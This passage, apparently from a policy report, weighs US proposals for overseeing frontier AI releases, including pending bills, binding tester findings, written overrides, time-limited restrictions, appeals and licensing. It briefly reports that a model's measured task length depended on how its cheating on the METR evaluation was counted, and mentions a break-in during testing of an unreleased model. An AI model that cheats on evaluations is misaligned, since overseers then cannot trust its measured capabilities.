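The larger Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill from the summer, with the same yearly funding, before the new Congress meets on January 3.

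The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules and license private verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would choose this official, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so the Senate wouldn't vote on the appointment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would carry it out.

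Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare FRONTIER with the two newest bills and call SAFE the strongest. Under SAFE, which has sponsors from both parties, government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, and CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. About 30 flagship models would come out in that time at the recent pace of about 20 a year.

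The Kill Switch Act targets emergencies after release. It would let Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others but leaves out incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

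Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 dies, and its sponsors must start again in a Congress where Democrats will hold both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

### Should the testers or the politicians decide?

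The argument for leaving the decision to officials is that it depends on more than test results. CAISI can find out whether a model breaks into a simulated bank, but not how much a month's delay would harm banks that want the model for defence. Someone also has to consider foreign rivals, allies and jobs. Voters can punish a president, but not a tester, for getting this wrong. Officials may also know things that the testers don't. Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, for example, was part of his job as Treasury secretary.

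The argument for binding findings is that officials respond to lobbying and to their own interests. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which a government secretly lets one party's national committee use a powerful new model before an election but refuses the other party's. A rule set in advance would make this harder. For example, it could bar companies from releasing a model that passes a certain attack test until the model's safeguards pass another test. Companies would know what they had to do, and nobody could persuade the testers to change the result.

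The tests aren't good enough to decide releases on their own. For example, a binding limit of 40 hours on METR's measure of task length would have cleared or blocked GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how METR counted the model's cheating. Limits also go out of date, and a body that had to follow an old one might hold back harmless models for months.

The American AI Security Act comes closest to making findings binding. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a covered model. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could release the model if the NSA missed the deadline. A short-staffed NSA would therefore lose its power over some models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, makes the same criticism of a plan for compulsory CAISI evaluations with default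 approval, since the requirement would matter only as far as CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

### Written reasons, time limits and appeals

A middle course is to let the reviewers' recommendation take effect unless a named official overrides it in writing within a few days. The official would keep the final word but would have to use it openly. The rule would cover both releasing a model the reviewers thought dangerous and holding back one they thought safe. Overriding the reviewers to release a model should require stronger reasons if the company plans to publish the model's weights, because nobody can undo that.

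One such override in American drug regulation came in December 2011, when the FDA was ready to let people of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled it, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, published a statement explaining why the agency disagreed. In April 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit. The public disagreement helped outsiders see what had happened, but the court order came 16 months after the override.

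With Mythos and Fable, Congress had to ask for the reasons afterwards. Six days after the export controls, two Democrats and two Republicans requested the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind them (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August five senators were still pressing for the standards the government used (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). With a duty to give reasons, officials would have released at least some of this information on the day they imposed the controls. They could send secret details to the congressional intelligence committees and publish the rest.

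Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to help a company much, since the hold on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and the restriction on Anthropic's models lasted less than three weeks. A restriction could expire after two weeks unless an official renewed it with new reasons. The company could appeal within that time to three experts with no stake in the case, as patent applicants could from 1836, and then to a court. The appeal panel would need its own list of cleared specialists, because the original reviewers couldn't judge their own work.

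Secrecy makes appeals harder but doesn't rule them out. In 2014 a federal appeals court heard the case of a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court couldn't review the president's judgement about national security, but it held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

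### Does this amount to licensing?

Some critics think the government shouldn't have a review body at all. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that any agency with the power to approve models would end up serving the big companies, punishing the president's enemies and leaving everyone unsure of the law. The danger of punishment is greater with AI than with most products, because people use models to write and speak. Londoño works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and also considers the FDA's approval process deeply flawed.

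But Londoño thinks the current arrangement is worse than an "FDA for AI". The FDA has to follow a law, decide on technical grounds and explain its decisions. The White House restricted Anthropic's models based on verbal evidence, using a power that nobody had expected it to use, and the company had to negotiate privately to get them back. Londoño wants Congress to replace this arrangement with clear rules that cover only significant risks.

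The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the present system licensing in all but name and wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overturn them. The best reply to critics of licensing is that the government has already shown it will stop a model when it is frightened enough, so refusing to create a formal process leaves that power without limits.

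The reply doesn't justify every kind of review body. Under MONITOR, a company would need permission for every covered model, so a slow regulator could delay safe ones. Under SAFE, the Secretary would have to decide to stop a particular model. An emergency power interferes less with ordinary releases, though companies might still wait for informal approval before launching, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Fear of capture is also reasonable when the regulator oversees only about five large companies. Published findings and staggered terms would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

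A licensing law would probably survive in court if Congress wrote it carefully. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an agency couldn't claim such a large power without a new law. They think the First Amendment probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system even if some speech were involved. They are more worried that normal rulemaking is too slow for AI.

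If courts did treat a model's release as speech, they would probably insist on many of the same safeguards. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because a cinema owner had no assurance of a prompt court decision. The Court held that censors had to act within a short, fixed time and then go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film.
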